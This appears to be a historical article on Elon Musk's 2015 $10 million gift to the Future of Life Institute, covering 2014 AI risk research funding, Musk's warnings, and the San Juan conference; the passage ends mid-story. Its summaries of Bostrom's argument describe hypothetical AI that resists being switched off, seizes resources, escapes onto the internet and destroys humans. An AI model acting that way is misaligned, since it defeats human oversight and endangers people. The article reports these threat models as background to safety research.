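# Elon Musk's 2015 Ten-Million-Dollar Gift to the Future of Life Institute

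## Musk, the Future of Life Institute and AI risk research in 2014

On January 15, 2015, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit less than a year old with no paid staff. The money was to fund a worldwide research program "aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity", according to the institute's announcement, which *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) relayed on the website Robohub the same day. Very few people did such research at the time, and they had very little money for it.

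In 2014 Musk was best known for running the rocket company SpaceX, as chief executive and chief technology officer, and the carmaker then called Tesla Motors, as co-founder and chief executive. He did not yet run an AI company, but he already had a minor role in AI risk research as an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had set up the centre to study risks of human extinction, or of damage so drastic and permanent that humanity's prospects never recover.

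Musk probably joined CSER's advisory board around the middle of 2014. CSER's notice welcoming him is undated, but the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014), a blog post of September 1, lists him among the centre's advisers, and in October CSER wrote that he had joined "several months ago". When Musk made his gift to FLI, the Cambridge centre highlighted its connection to him in the headline "CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme" (CSER, 2015). Its report said that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

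### Superintelligence and the research on its risks

The worry was about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody had built one. The AI that people met in 2014 included Siri, early self-driving cars and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" familiar with his book *Superintelligence*, which came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. In an interview for Reason's *How To Thwart A Robot Apocalypse* (2014), he said that machines whose general intelligence surpassed ours would be in a very powerful position. Musk read the book, among other things, before he made his gift.

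Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, described Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which somebody programs a machine to get as many paper clips as possible. The machine begins by collecting them, then works out that it could get more if it were smarter, so it starts improving its own algorithm and its power grows rapidly. With nothing to restrain it, it goes on to buy paper clips, then to steal them, and perhaps ends by converting the whole Earth into a paper-clip factory. Bostrom's point, as Chen reported it, was that a powerful and wholly nonhuman agent without common sense would be dangerous enough, even without the hostile organization that people imagine programming software to conquer the world.

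The paper-clip story depends heavily on the machine improving itself. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, an op-ed that appeared by early May 2014 under the names of the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, traced this idea to Irving Good, who in 1965 had described machines of superhuman intelligence that could repeatedly improve their own design. The four scientists argued that such machines are possible because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged in ways that compute better than a human brain does. Neither their argument nor the paper-clip story gives a date or a probability for such machines. The story shows only that a harmless-sounding goal would be poor protection if such a machine ever existed.

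The op-ed also distinguished several kinds of harm. The near-term concern was weapons that choose and attack their own targets, and the medium-term concern was an economy that AI might make both richer and more disrupted. Superintelligence, the long-term concern, was a different kind of problem. The op-ed argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all."

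Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later added money to Musk's gift, made the case more cautiously. It thought it plausible that AI systems would match human performance at a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century." It thought the results could be extremely good but might also include deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents.

AI risk research, which many people in the field call AI safety research, is technical and policy work on how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. A technical researcher might ask how to give a machine a goal that stays harmless however capable the machine becomes. A policy researcher might ask what governments should do if a superintelligence looked likely, or how to keep weapons under human control.

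### The institute before the gift

Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded FLI with four others. One was Tallinn, who had also helped start the Cambridge centre. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* gives the affiliations of the other three: Viktoriya Krakovna was at Harvard, Meia Chita-Tegmark was at Boston University, and Anthony Aguirre was a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

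Accounts differ slightly on when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* gives March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* gives May, the month of the public launch. The earlier date fits the other evidence better. Hawking and his co-authors already counted FLI among the institutes working on AI risk in their op-ed, which Moss (2014) mentioned on a Cambridge philosophy page on May 6, more than two weeks before the launch.

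The Future of Life Institute held its launch event on the evening of Saturday, May 24, in an MIT auditorium. According to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), the actor Alan Alda moderated a panel discussion on "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks." George Church spoke about synthetic biology, Ting Wu about personal genetics, Andrew McAfee about the economic effects of new machines, Wilczek about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn about long-term AI.

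Although AI took up much of the evening, the institute had not set itself up as an AI organization. A week later, CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quoted its mission as supporting research and initiatives for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". The statement refers to new technologies in general and does not mention AI. In the summer of 2014, it would have been hard to predict that FLI would be running a grant program for computer scientists within a year.

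Three days before Musk's pledge became public, The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) described the Future of Life Institute as "volunteer-run". The institute's *About us* says that Krakovna coordinated the volunteers. Open Philanthropy, which worked closely with the institute during 2015, considered an all-volunteer organization "somewhat risky in general" but granted that the arrangement kept expenses low.

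They were certainly low. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page on which the newsroom collects the institute's tax filings, has these figures for 2014:

| Item on the 2014 return | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income, all of it from contributions | $201,329 |
| Spending | $22,410 |
| Salaries and officers' pay | $0 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $178,919 |

The return lists all five founders as unpaid officers or directors, with Tegmark as president, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, Krakovna as secretary, and Aguirre and Tallinn as directors. Its figures cover less than a full year because the institute began in the spring. Musk's pledge was about fifty times what FLI took in during 2014 and more than four hundred times what it spent.

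The institute had well-known people on its scientific advisory board, including Hawking, Musk and the actor Morgan Freeman, according to The Register. Gizmodo also lists Rees, Church and Bostrom, and the announcement of the gift mentions two AI researchers, Russell and Francesca Rossi. Going by The Register's report, Musk was an adviser to the institute at least a few days before he became a donor.

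Many of these people knew one another from Cambridge. Rees had co-founded CSER. Moss noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were on its advisory board, and Church and Bostrom also had posts there. A donor who wanted to support work on AI risk in 2014 would have met much the same people at either CSER or the Future of Life Institute, and Musk was an adviser to both.

### The other organizations and their budgets

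Hawking and his co-authors complained in The Independent that there was "little serious research" on these questions outside nonprofit institutes, and they named four: CSER, FLI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were hardly neutral, since Tegmark had just founded FLI, three of the authors advised CSER, and the Future of Humanity Institute's notice of FLI's launch listed Wilczek as an FLI board member. But reporters with no such ties had the same impression. In August, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that Tech Times and Business Insider had both remarked on how few research centers examined the subject.

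The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical and technical work. Bostrom founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. It existed from 2005 to 2024 (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). Its members worked mainly on what they called macrostrategy, the largest questions about humanity's long-run future and what to do about them now.

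The best source on funding is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar. He estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014. MIRI and FHI did almost all the work, in roughly equal parts, and they account for the entire sum, which suggests that the Cambridge centre and FLI spent too little on AI that year to be counted. The technical work also lacked variety. FHI did only a limited amount, and MIRI followed a fairly narrow agenda of its own that gave little attention to deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on which most later progress in AI has depended.

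Farquhar's estimate counted organizations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, which he identified from their own descriptions or from people in the field. He acknowledged that this left out mainstream computer science on verification and control, in which researchers try to prove that a program does what its designers intended or to keep a system within safe bounds. Some of that work may well have been relevant, but nobody had a good way of telling how much. He also warned that he might have missed some organizations. Including verification would make the total much larger. For work motivated by worry about superintelligence, though, the estimate would have to be badly wrong for Musk's pledge not to be large relative to the field's spending. The pledge equaled between five and six years of spending on Farquhar's figure, and nearly three years if the true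 figure was twice as high.

That comparison somewhat overstates the gift's relative size, because it sets a single year's spending against money that researchers would use over several years. The field was also growing without the gift. Farquhar estimated 2015 spending at about $3.3 million, nearly double the previous year's, assuming that FLI's grantees spent nothing until 2016. Most of the increase came from MIRI and the first industry researchers to take up the subject.

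AI risk research received very little money compared with ordinary AI research. The National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine, has a division for Information and Intelligent Systems, which supports AI and other computing research. The division's budget for fiscal 2014 was $184.87 million, according to figures that AI Impacts collected. AI risk research had just under 1 percent of that amount. Musk's $10 million would have increased the division's budget by about 5 percent for one year.

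In 2014, a computer scientist at an ordinary university who became interested in AI risk had nowhere obvious to apply for money. MIRI and FHI spent what they had on their own research, and Open Philanthropy did not name AI a priority cause until March 2015. Open Philanthropy regarded the request for proposals that FLI issued with Musk's money as "the first formal RFP in this field". FLI's *Finances* goes a little further, crediting Musk with seed funding for "the world's first academic grant program in AI safety". Open Philanthropy co-funded the program and FLI ran it, so both have reason to think well of it, but Farquhar's figures for 2014 rule out an earlier program of any significant size.

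## Why Musk gave: his reading, his warnings and his dealings with AI companies

Musk later said that his worry about AI grew out of a conversation with Demis Hassabis in 2012, two years before Bostrom's book came out. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer, had co-founded the London company DeepMind to build a machine that could do anything a human brain can. Musk's public warnings started only in the spring of 2014. The evidence for anything earlier is people's memories, mostly recorded about a decade afterward, and Musk gave some of his during a lawsuit.

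### The conversation with Demis Hassabis

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, recounts, partly in Hassabis's words, how Hassabis and Musk met at a conference in 2012. Hassabis then visited SpaceX's rocket factory, where Musk explained in the canteen that going to Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilization ended it on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, since machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right.

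*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI industry by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), gives a more pointed version of Hassabis's reply. In it, he said the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists and destroy humanity there too. The difference matters for Musk's motives. A Mars colony could help humanity survive an asteroid hitting Earth, but it would offer little protection from machines that could also build rockets. If Hassabis did put it that way, he was telling Musk that SpaceX would not protect humanity from this danger.

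In *Complaint*, the filing that opened his lawsuit against the AI lab OpenAI, Musk (2024) also places the conversation at the factory in Hawthorne, California, and alleges that he became increasingly concerned after it. The three accounts agree on the place, the subject and roughly the year, but they all date from at least eleven years later and probably rely on the same two men. They even differ on why Musk wanted to colonize Mars. Metz and colleagues mention overpopulation, which is not among the reasons Isaacson gives.

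Musk's statements from 2014, when he had no lawsuit to win, are better support. In a CNBC interview that June, he answered a question about escaping to Mars by saying that the AI would chase people there pretty quickly. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reported that he made the same point at a Vanity Fair conference in October, saying that an AI apocalypse "may follow people from Earth." This is Hassabis's argument as the Times tells it. Musk could have thought of it himself, but he was making it nine years before Isaacson and the Times told the story.

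His interest in AI may be older than his fear of it, though the evidence is again his own recollection, and a flattering one. Emerj, a business website that catalogued Musk's public statements on AI, lists an October 2015 talk at Stanford in which he recalled identifying AI in college as one of a handful of things that would greatly affect humanity. The others were the internet, sustainable energy, genetics and life on more than one planet.

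### The warnings of 2014

The earliest public statement Emerj found comes from a video of April 12, 2014, in which Musk and the investor Steve Jurvetson mostly joked. Jurvetson mentioned that SpaceX had a data center called Cyberdyne Systems, the name of the company behind the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Musk was a little more serious on June 17, when he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology. He also brought up *Terminator*, and when the hosts asked what anyone could do about the danger, he answered "I don't know", adding only that some outcomes were scary and that people should try to ensure good ones.

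Early that August, Musk recommended Bostrom's book in a tweet and urged great care with AI, which he called "potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable." A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system, so Musk was suggesting that humanity's role in history might be to switch on its successor. Most copies of the tweets are dated August 3, but the one printed in The New York Times (2018) is dated 10:33 p.m. on August 2, presumably because of time zones.

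The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* noted that, besides Bostrom's work, Musk recommended *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, which deals with the same danger.

Pasick, in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, explained the tweets to readers with quotations from Bostrom, Barrat and others who wrote about the problem. The argument that they shared runs roughly as follows:

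1. Once a machine can improve its own intelligence, it may quickly become far more intelligent than any person.
2. Intelligence does not bring kindness with it. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, and Bostrom thought it "probably technically easier" to build one that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare.
3. Whatever its goal, the machine would have reasons to protect itself and to gather resources, because it could not finish the job if somebody switched it off or if it ran out of materials.
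4. People use the same resources and might reach for the switch. The machine could therefore destroy them without hating them, much as builders destroy an ant colony. (The ants come from Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute.)

The argument concludes that if somebody builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it a safe goal, the result could be human extinction. It does not settle whether or when that might happen. In the passage that Pasick quoted, Bostrom also allowed that people might "through deliberate effort" build a superintelligence that did value human welfare.

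By October Musk was using the vocabulary of this argument. At the Vanity Fair conference on October 6 he worried about a superintelligence capable of "recursive self-improvement", and about one whose "utility function", meaning the quantity it tries to maximize, was bad for humanity. His example was a program for getting rid of spam that concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans. This has the same structure as Bostrom's paper clips example, but it is closer to one by Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, which Pasick had quoted in August. Armstrong imagined a superintelligent antivirus program that kills everybody and shuts down every computer, so that nobody will send any more viruses. It is unclear whether Musk got his example from Armstrong.

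His best-known warning came on October 24, at a symposium for the centennial of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was close to being ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, Musk answered neither question. He said that if he had to guess, AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and that he was increasingly inclined to favor some regulatory oversight, nationally and perhaps internationally. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said. In the stories, he added, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out." When the questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000 going to Mars, Musk replied that HAL, the murderous computer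 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a puppy dog by comparison.

The demon is a fair image for one part of Bostrom's case, the danger of overconfidence about control, but it otherwise changes his argument considerably. Bostrom's machine is merely indifferent, not malicious like a demon. He also thought that deliberate effort might succeed, while Musk's summoner always fails. Musk applied "if I had to guess" only to AI's rank among the threats, and described the summoning in the present tense, as something already happening.

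In November he went further, putting the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" at five years away, or ten at most, in a comment submitted to Edge.org, a website where scientists and other intellectuals discuss ideas. He wrote that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could have any idea how fast the field was moving. He credited the leading companies with great steps toward safety, but doubted they could keep a bad superintelligence from escaping onto the internet. The comment soon disappeared from the site.

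Not everyone who already worried about AI was convinced. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on a forum for such readers, the opening post compared his figures with a survey of forecasts by MIRI, the Berkeley research institute, which suggested a later and much less certain date. One poster, who said he was developing AI himself, objected that a programmer could build a machine that never wants to leave its box. Another replied that this might hold for the first machine, but asked how sure anyone could be after it had redesigned itself twenty times. Musk's deadline did not settle that question, which is central to Bostrom's argument. The ten years ran out in November 2024, and whether he was right depends on what he meant by "seriously dangerous."

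Musk kept the mechanism of Bostrom's argument, in which an ordinary goal leads a very capable machine to disaster, but he warned that the disaster was near, where Bostrom had treated it as conditional. He also left out the remedy. In June he did not know what to do, and in October he wanted regulation. In these 2014 remarks he never proposed research on how to give a machine a safe goal, which is the sort of work his $10 million would mostly fund three months later.

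### Whether the book led to the gift

Musk's gift is easily explained as a response to an alarming book he had read. The New York Times discussed the gift, the founding of OpenAI and the August tweet together in its 2018 article and wrote that Musk's message aligned him with Bostrom. The AI developer on the forum was ruder, saying that Bostrom had emotionally influenced Musk and that neither man was a computer scientist.

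Musk's concern about AI seems to predate Bostrom's book. He had talked about dangerous AI on television the month before the book came out and, less seriously, in the April video. If the later accounts of his conversation with Hassabis are even roughly right, he had been thinking about the danger since 2012. He might have seen Bostrom's earlier papers or a draft of the book, but nothing he said that spring suggests it; he referred to *Terminator* instead.

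The book could still have turned a vague worry into a large gift. Musk became more specific after August. In June he could say only that there were scary outcomes, but four months later he was explaining how a spam filter might end humanity. His tone also became much more urgent. Reading a persuasive book could explain these changes, but so could talking to DeepMind, the source he cited in the Edge comment.

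*Superintelligence* may explain why Musk wanted to spend money on the problem in 2015, but it doesn't explain why he gave it to the Future of Life Institute, for grants open to researchers anywhere. A reader moved to give by the book alone might well have chosen Bostrom's own institute at Oxford, which was much older.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

On April 28, 2026, Musk gave a jury in Oakland, California, a much simpler account of OpenAI's origin. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Page co-founded Google and had been a close friend of Musk's for more than a decade. The word, usually spelled "speciesist", means someone who is biased in favor of their own species. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at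 OpenAI trial*, Musk said that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine so long as the AI survived.

Page sounds less callous in Isaacson's account, where he asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He also asks why a consciousness copied into a machine would be less valuable than a human one. Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. They disagreed about whether humanity matters for its own sake or only because it is conscious. On the second view, losing humanity might be acceptable, but only if the machines that replaced it were conscious, a condition Musk left out of his testimony.

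The insult could explain the gift to the Future of Life Institute only if it came before January 2015, and the accounts differ on the date:

| Account | Date of the quarrel | What the account relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Isaacson | Musk's 2013 birthday party, in Napa Valley | A biographer's conversations with Musk and others |
| Musk, in his 2024 complaint | 2013 | Wording very close to Isaacson's |
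| Metz and colleagues | Musk's 44th birthday party, July 2015, in Napa Valley | More than 80 interviews, including two with party guests |
| Roytburg, on the 2026 testimony | A meeting in 2015 | A reporter's paraphrase of what Musk told the court |

Musk's lawyers very probably took the complaint's description of the quarrel from Isaacson's extract, since it follows the extract phrase by phrase and repeats a misplaced hyphen in "artificial intelligence-systems". The complaint is therefore not independent evidence for Isaacson's date. The lawyers seem to have relied on the press elsewhere too. The complaint includes a story about a DeepMind investor who remarked that the best thing he could do for the human race was to shoot Hassabis. Peter Thiel had told the same story in Vanity Fair's *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), but in his version the investor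 was joking.

That leaves Isaacson's account and the Times's, and the Times's is better supported. Metz and colleagues had two guests as sources, and they give the month, the length of the party and the fire pit where the two men argued. Their date also fits the events they report next. Musk and Page stopped speaking soon afterward, and a few weeks later Musk dined with Sam Altman, with whom he then founded OpenAI. Isaacson's order of events also looks unreliable for this period. He puts the only meeting of a safety council for DeepMind before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015, while Metz and colleagues date what appears to be the same meeting to August 14 of that year.

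Page's public remarks also make a serious falling-out in 2013 unlikely. According to Fortune (2023), Page told the interviewer Charlie Rose in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity." It would be odd for Page to give that reason if he had recently criticized Musk for his attachment to humanity. The remark does not rule out Isaacson's date, however, since the two could have argued at a party and stayed friends.

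If the quarrel took place in July 2015, almost six months after the pledge, it cannot have caused the gift. Even if Isaacson is right about 2013, Musk has used the story to explain OpenAI, not the gift. He also told it under oath as the plaintiff in a case about OpenAI's purpose, where it helped him appear as the founder who cared about humanity. The two men may well have argued about AI earlier and more than once. Musk told Vanity Fair in 2017 that he had talked with Page about it many times, and according to Metz and colleagues he later called the insult "the last straw", which implies there had been others.

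### Google, money and reputation

Musk had a dispute with Google before he gave. At the end of 2013 he heard that the company planned to buy DeepMind. Isaacson writes that Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to stop the deal, and that during a party in Los Angeles they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype trying to talk Hassabis out of selling. Musk argued that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry." Hassabis sold to Google anyway, and the news came out in January 2014. Musk then began hosting dinners about how to counter Google and promote AI safety.

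Most of this is recollection, but the timing gives it some support. Musk's first known public remarks about dangerous AI came within three months of the sale, and he singled out DeepMind in the Edge comment that November. He still feared the company in December 2018, when he wrote in an email that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." The email came out through the trial, and PC Gamer published it.

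The gift makes little sense as a move against Google, though. Grants for research on safe AI would not slow DeepMind down or create a competitor, and Google's engineers could read the results too. OpenAI fits this motive, as a lab that would build the technology itself and share it. Still, distrust of Google probably made Musk more worried about AI in general, and so more willing to pay for research on it.

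There is even less evidence for a financial motive. Musk's stake in DeepMind had ended a year before the pledge, when Google bought the company, and Metz and colleagues report that he made a profit. His donation to a nonprofit's grant program gave him no share in whatever the researchers found. Emerj raised the possibility that Musk's warnings might benefit him indirectly by leading to regulation of Google and Facebook, but thought it "somewhat unlikely."

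OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, pressed a similar point at the 2026 trial. His cross-examination implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. The events of 2014 partly fit that suspicion, since Musk made his warnings public only after he had failed to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind. But Savitt was defending a client against a claim for more than $150 billion, and his evidence mostly concerned Musk's later struggle for control of OpenAI. It is also hard to see how paying university researchers to study AI's risks could have given Musk control of AI.

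Reputation is the hardest motive to judge, because almost any large public gift improves the donor's. But Musk's warnings had brought him a great deal of attention, some of it unwelcome, and someone who wanted only to be admired could have found a safer cause. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who told CNBC that with so many wars and so much surveillance in the world, worrying about AI was "irrelevant." In November the comedian Stephen Colbert made fun of the warnings on television.

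Musk did mind looking foolish, however. In the Edge comment he wrote that he was not "crying wolf about something I don't understand" and added, "I am not alone in thinking we should be worried." Two months later the institute published an open letter on AI research signed by many experts, and Musk gave this as his reason for the gift. In the announcement that Siegel relayed, he pointed to the "leading AI researchers" who were calling AI safety important, and said that he agreed with them and was therefore committing the $10 million.

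This is the only reason Musk is on record as giving for the gift at the time. It comes from a press announcement promoting both the letter and the donation, so it is unlikely to be a full account of his motives. Musk had called AI probably the biggest existential threat before any of those researchers signed, so this reason cannot explain why he was worried. But it helps explain why he gave when he did, and why he paid for research after a year of talking about demons and regulators. According to CSER, the announcement came after Musk attended the institute's conference on the future of AI. There he met many people who shared some of his concern and knew how to work on it.

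## The Puerto Rico conference and the announcement of January 2015

Musk had already offered the money by the time he arrived at the institute's conference. The fullest account of how he came to offer it is in the epilogue of *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book on the future of AI. Tegmark is hardly neutral, since he ran the organization that received the gift, dedicated the book to its team, and writes that he liked Musk instantly. But he took part in most of what he describes and published within three years, and other sources confirm several of his dates.

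He was also at the party in Napa Valley where Larry Page called Musk a "specieist". He dates the party to July 18, 2015, six months after the gift, which strongly supports the Times's date over Isaacson's.

### Tegmark's approach to Musk

AI was the founders' priority almost from the start, although the institute's published mission did not mention it. On March 15, 2014, about thirty students, professors and others met at Tegmark's house and broadly agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. According to Tegmark, mainstream AI researchers often dismissed talk of risk as scaremongering, and many who did worry kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmists. The founders decided to bring the leading researchers together and have a list of concrete projects ready for them. Their most ambitious hope was that someone might then fund the work.

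Musk's August tweet about Bostrom's book brought him to the institute's attention. Tegmark got in touch, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later, probably in late August. Musk agreed to join the scientific advisory board and attend the conference. He also said he might fund a research program, which the institute would announce there. Tegmark mentions no sum at this stage.

Tegmark and Musk first met in person in October, in a small green room at MIT, moments after Musk had told an audience that artificial intelligence was like "summoning the demon." Tegmark was impressed by Musk but dismayed by the press coverage. Musk had talked for an hour about space, yet most of the press reported only the demon remark, under headlines such as Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). Partly because of this coverage, the organizers barred reporters from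 the conference, where Musk announced his gift. Tegmark had concluded that journalists had an incentive to play up disagreement, and he wanted researchers to find common ground.

The plan nearly fell through on December 27, when Musk told Tegmark over a bad phone line to Uruguay, "I don't think this is gonna work." He feared that a safety research program would create a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would push ahead while paying lip service to safety. Tegmark argued for the benefits of making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it.

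That reply only partly answers the objection. A company could cite a growing field of safety research as a reason to carry on even if the research had solved nothing, and a larger field would make that excuse more convincing. Tegmark's case works only if the people who take up safety research change how AI gets built. But the reply seems to have satisfied Musk. After the call dropped, he emailed an offer of $5 million over three years, then added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

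Tegmark gives no indication in his account that he had asked for the larger figure. Even the smaller one would have come to about $1.7 million a year, roughly what Farquhar estimated the whole field spent in 2014.

### The conference in San Juan

"The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" ran from the evening of Friday, January 2, to lunchtime on Monday, January 5, 2015, in San Juan, Puerto Rico. About 80 people came. The organizers were outsiders to the field with a controversial subject, so they worked hard to attract people, choosing a beach resort in January, making attendance free at Tallinn's expense, and picking the least alarming title they could think of. Tegmark gives Stuart Russell most of the credit for bringing in the field's leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the full scientific committee, which included all three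 founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

The participants came from varied backgrounds, according to their biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, and Tom Mitchell was a past president. Other participants included Bostrom, several MIRI researchers, economists, law professors, a hedge fund partner, and Howie Lempel, who investigated global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy.

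Only one of the four main sessions was devoted to superintelligence. It took place on Sunday afternoon under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The others covered jobs and the economy, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and law and ethics. According to the program for the legal session, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The organizers left the early afternoons for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach.

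Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that researchers would stop arguing about how afraid to be and agree on projects they could start right away. This suited a group with very different expectations. In a poll of the AI researchers there, the median estimate for when human-level AI would be at least 50 percent likely was 2055, but some guessed that it would take hundreds of years. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewarding it), passionately argued that digital life is a desirable next step in evolution and that people should let it be free. Researchers could agree on projects without settling these questions, since even someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away may want proof that the software in a car works.

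The discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, an early 2015 post on the forum Less Wrong, the organizers did not make the conference public until it was over. The secrecy probably helped people speak more frankly, but it also means that outsiders know the meeting mainly from its program, its slides and the memories of attendees who were very pleased with it.

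### The open letter and the research priorities

Before the conference, the institute collected research ideas from around the world. Russell and a group of young volunteers, including Daniel Dewey, János Krámar and Richard Mallah, condensed them into a document on research priorities. The participants suggested improvements, and the organizers then passed around a short open letter endorsing the research.

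The letter has four paragraphs. Its signers wrote that the potential benefits of AI were huge, that the end of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", and that it was important to research how to reap these benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The twelve-page priorities document is much more specific. Some of its questions are for lawyers and economists, such as who should answer for a mistake by an autonomous weapon, or how to manage the loss of jobs. For computer scientists, the document divides the problem of making AI robust into four parts, which a self-driving car can illustrate:

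- **Verification** ("Did I build the system right?"). Engineers try to prove that the software meets its specification, for instance that the car always brakes when its sensors report an obstacle.
- **Validity** ("Did I build the right system?"). The specification itself may be bad. A car designed only to minimize travel time could meet its specification perfectly by speeding through a school zone.
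- **Security.** Nobody should be able to hijack the car from outside.
- **Control** ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"). People need to be able to take over and correct the car after something has gone wrong.

The document ends by discussing a question from Horvitz about whether people might one day lose control of superintelligent systems that do not act as humans wish, and what research would help. Existing methods, including reinforcement learning, seemed inadequate for controlling such systems, so the document calls for new ones.

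Almost everyone at the conference signed the letter. It had more than 150 signatures when the institute published it, and eventually more than 8,000. The signers included Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Norvig, and the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious. The letter owed its authority to the well-known AI researchers among the signers. The institute took signatures through a page on its website, so the later total is not a count of experts. Volunteers checked the names by hand and removed entries such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet".

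Researchers who signed the letter agreed that safety was a proper subject for research, a much weaker claim than Musk's view that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. Tegmark points out that "pitfalls" was the most alarming word in the letter. One signer, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, believed that one-sided media attention to the risks was hurting the field's reputation.

Even so, the letter was very useful to Musk. Critics could dismiss his warnings because he was not an AI researcher, but this became harder once leading AI researchers had publicly called for work on safety. The grant program also needed capable applicants, and researchers who feared for their reputations might have stayed away. Applying looked much safer with the president of the AAAI at the conference and so many prominent colleagues among the signatories. The priorities document gave applicants a choice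 of problems, and it meant that a donor from outside the field did not have to guess which ones deserved money.

### The announcement and the delay

Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, the institute's year-end review, that Musk announced a $10 million donation at the end of the conference. The public statement, however, is dated January 15, ten days after the participants went home. According to Tegmark, Musk announced the gift on the conference's last evening, Sunday, January 4, but did not name the amount, and the participants had to keep the gift secret.

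Musk went through the detailed plans for the grants with Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark in their hotel room and approved them. The next day they filmed an interview with him about why he wanted to support the research. Tegmark scheduled the announcement for 7 p.m., after the session on superintelligence. On the afternoon of the planned announcement, fifteen minutes before they were due to leave for that session, Musk's assistant called to say that Musk might not be able to go through with it.

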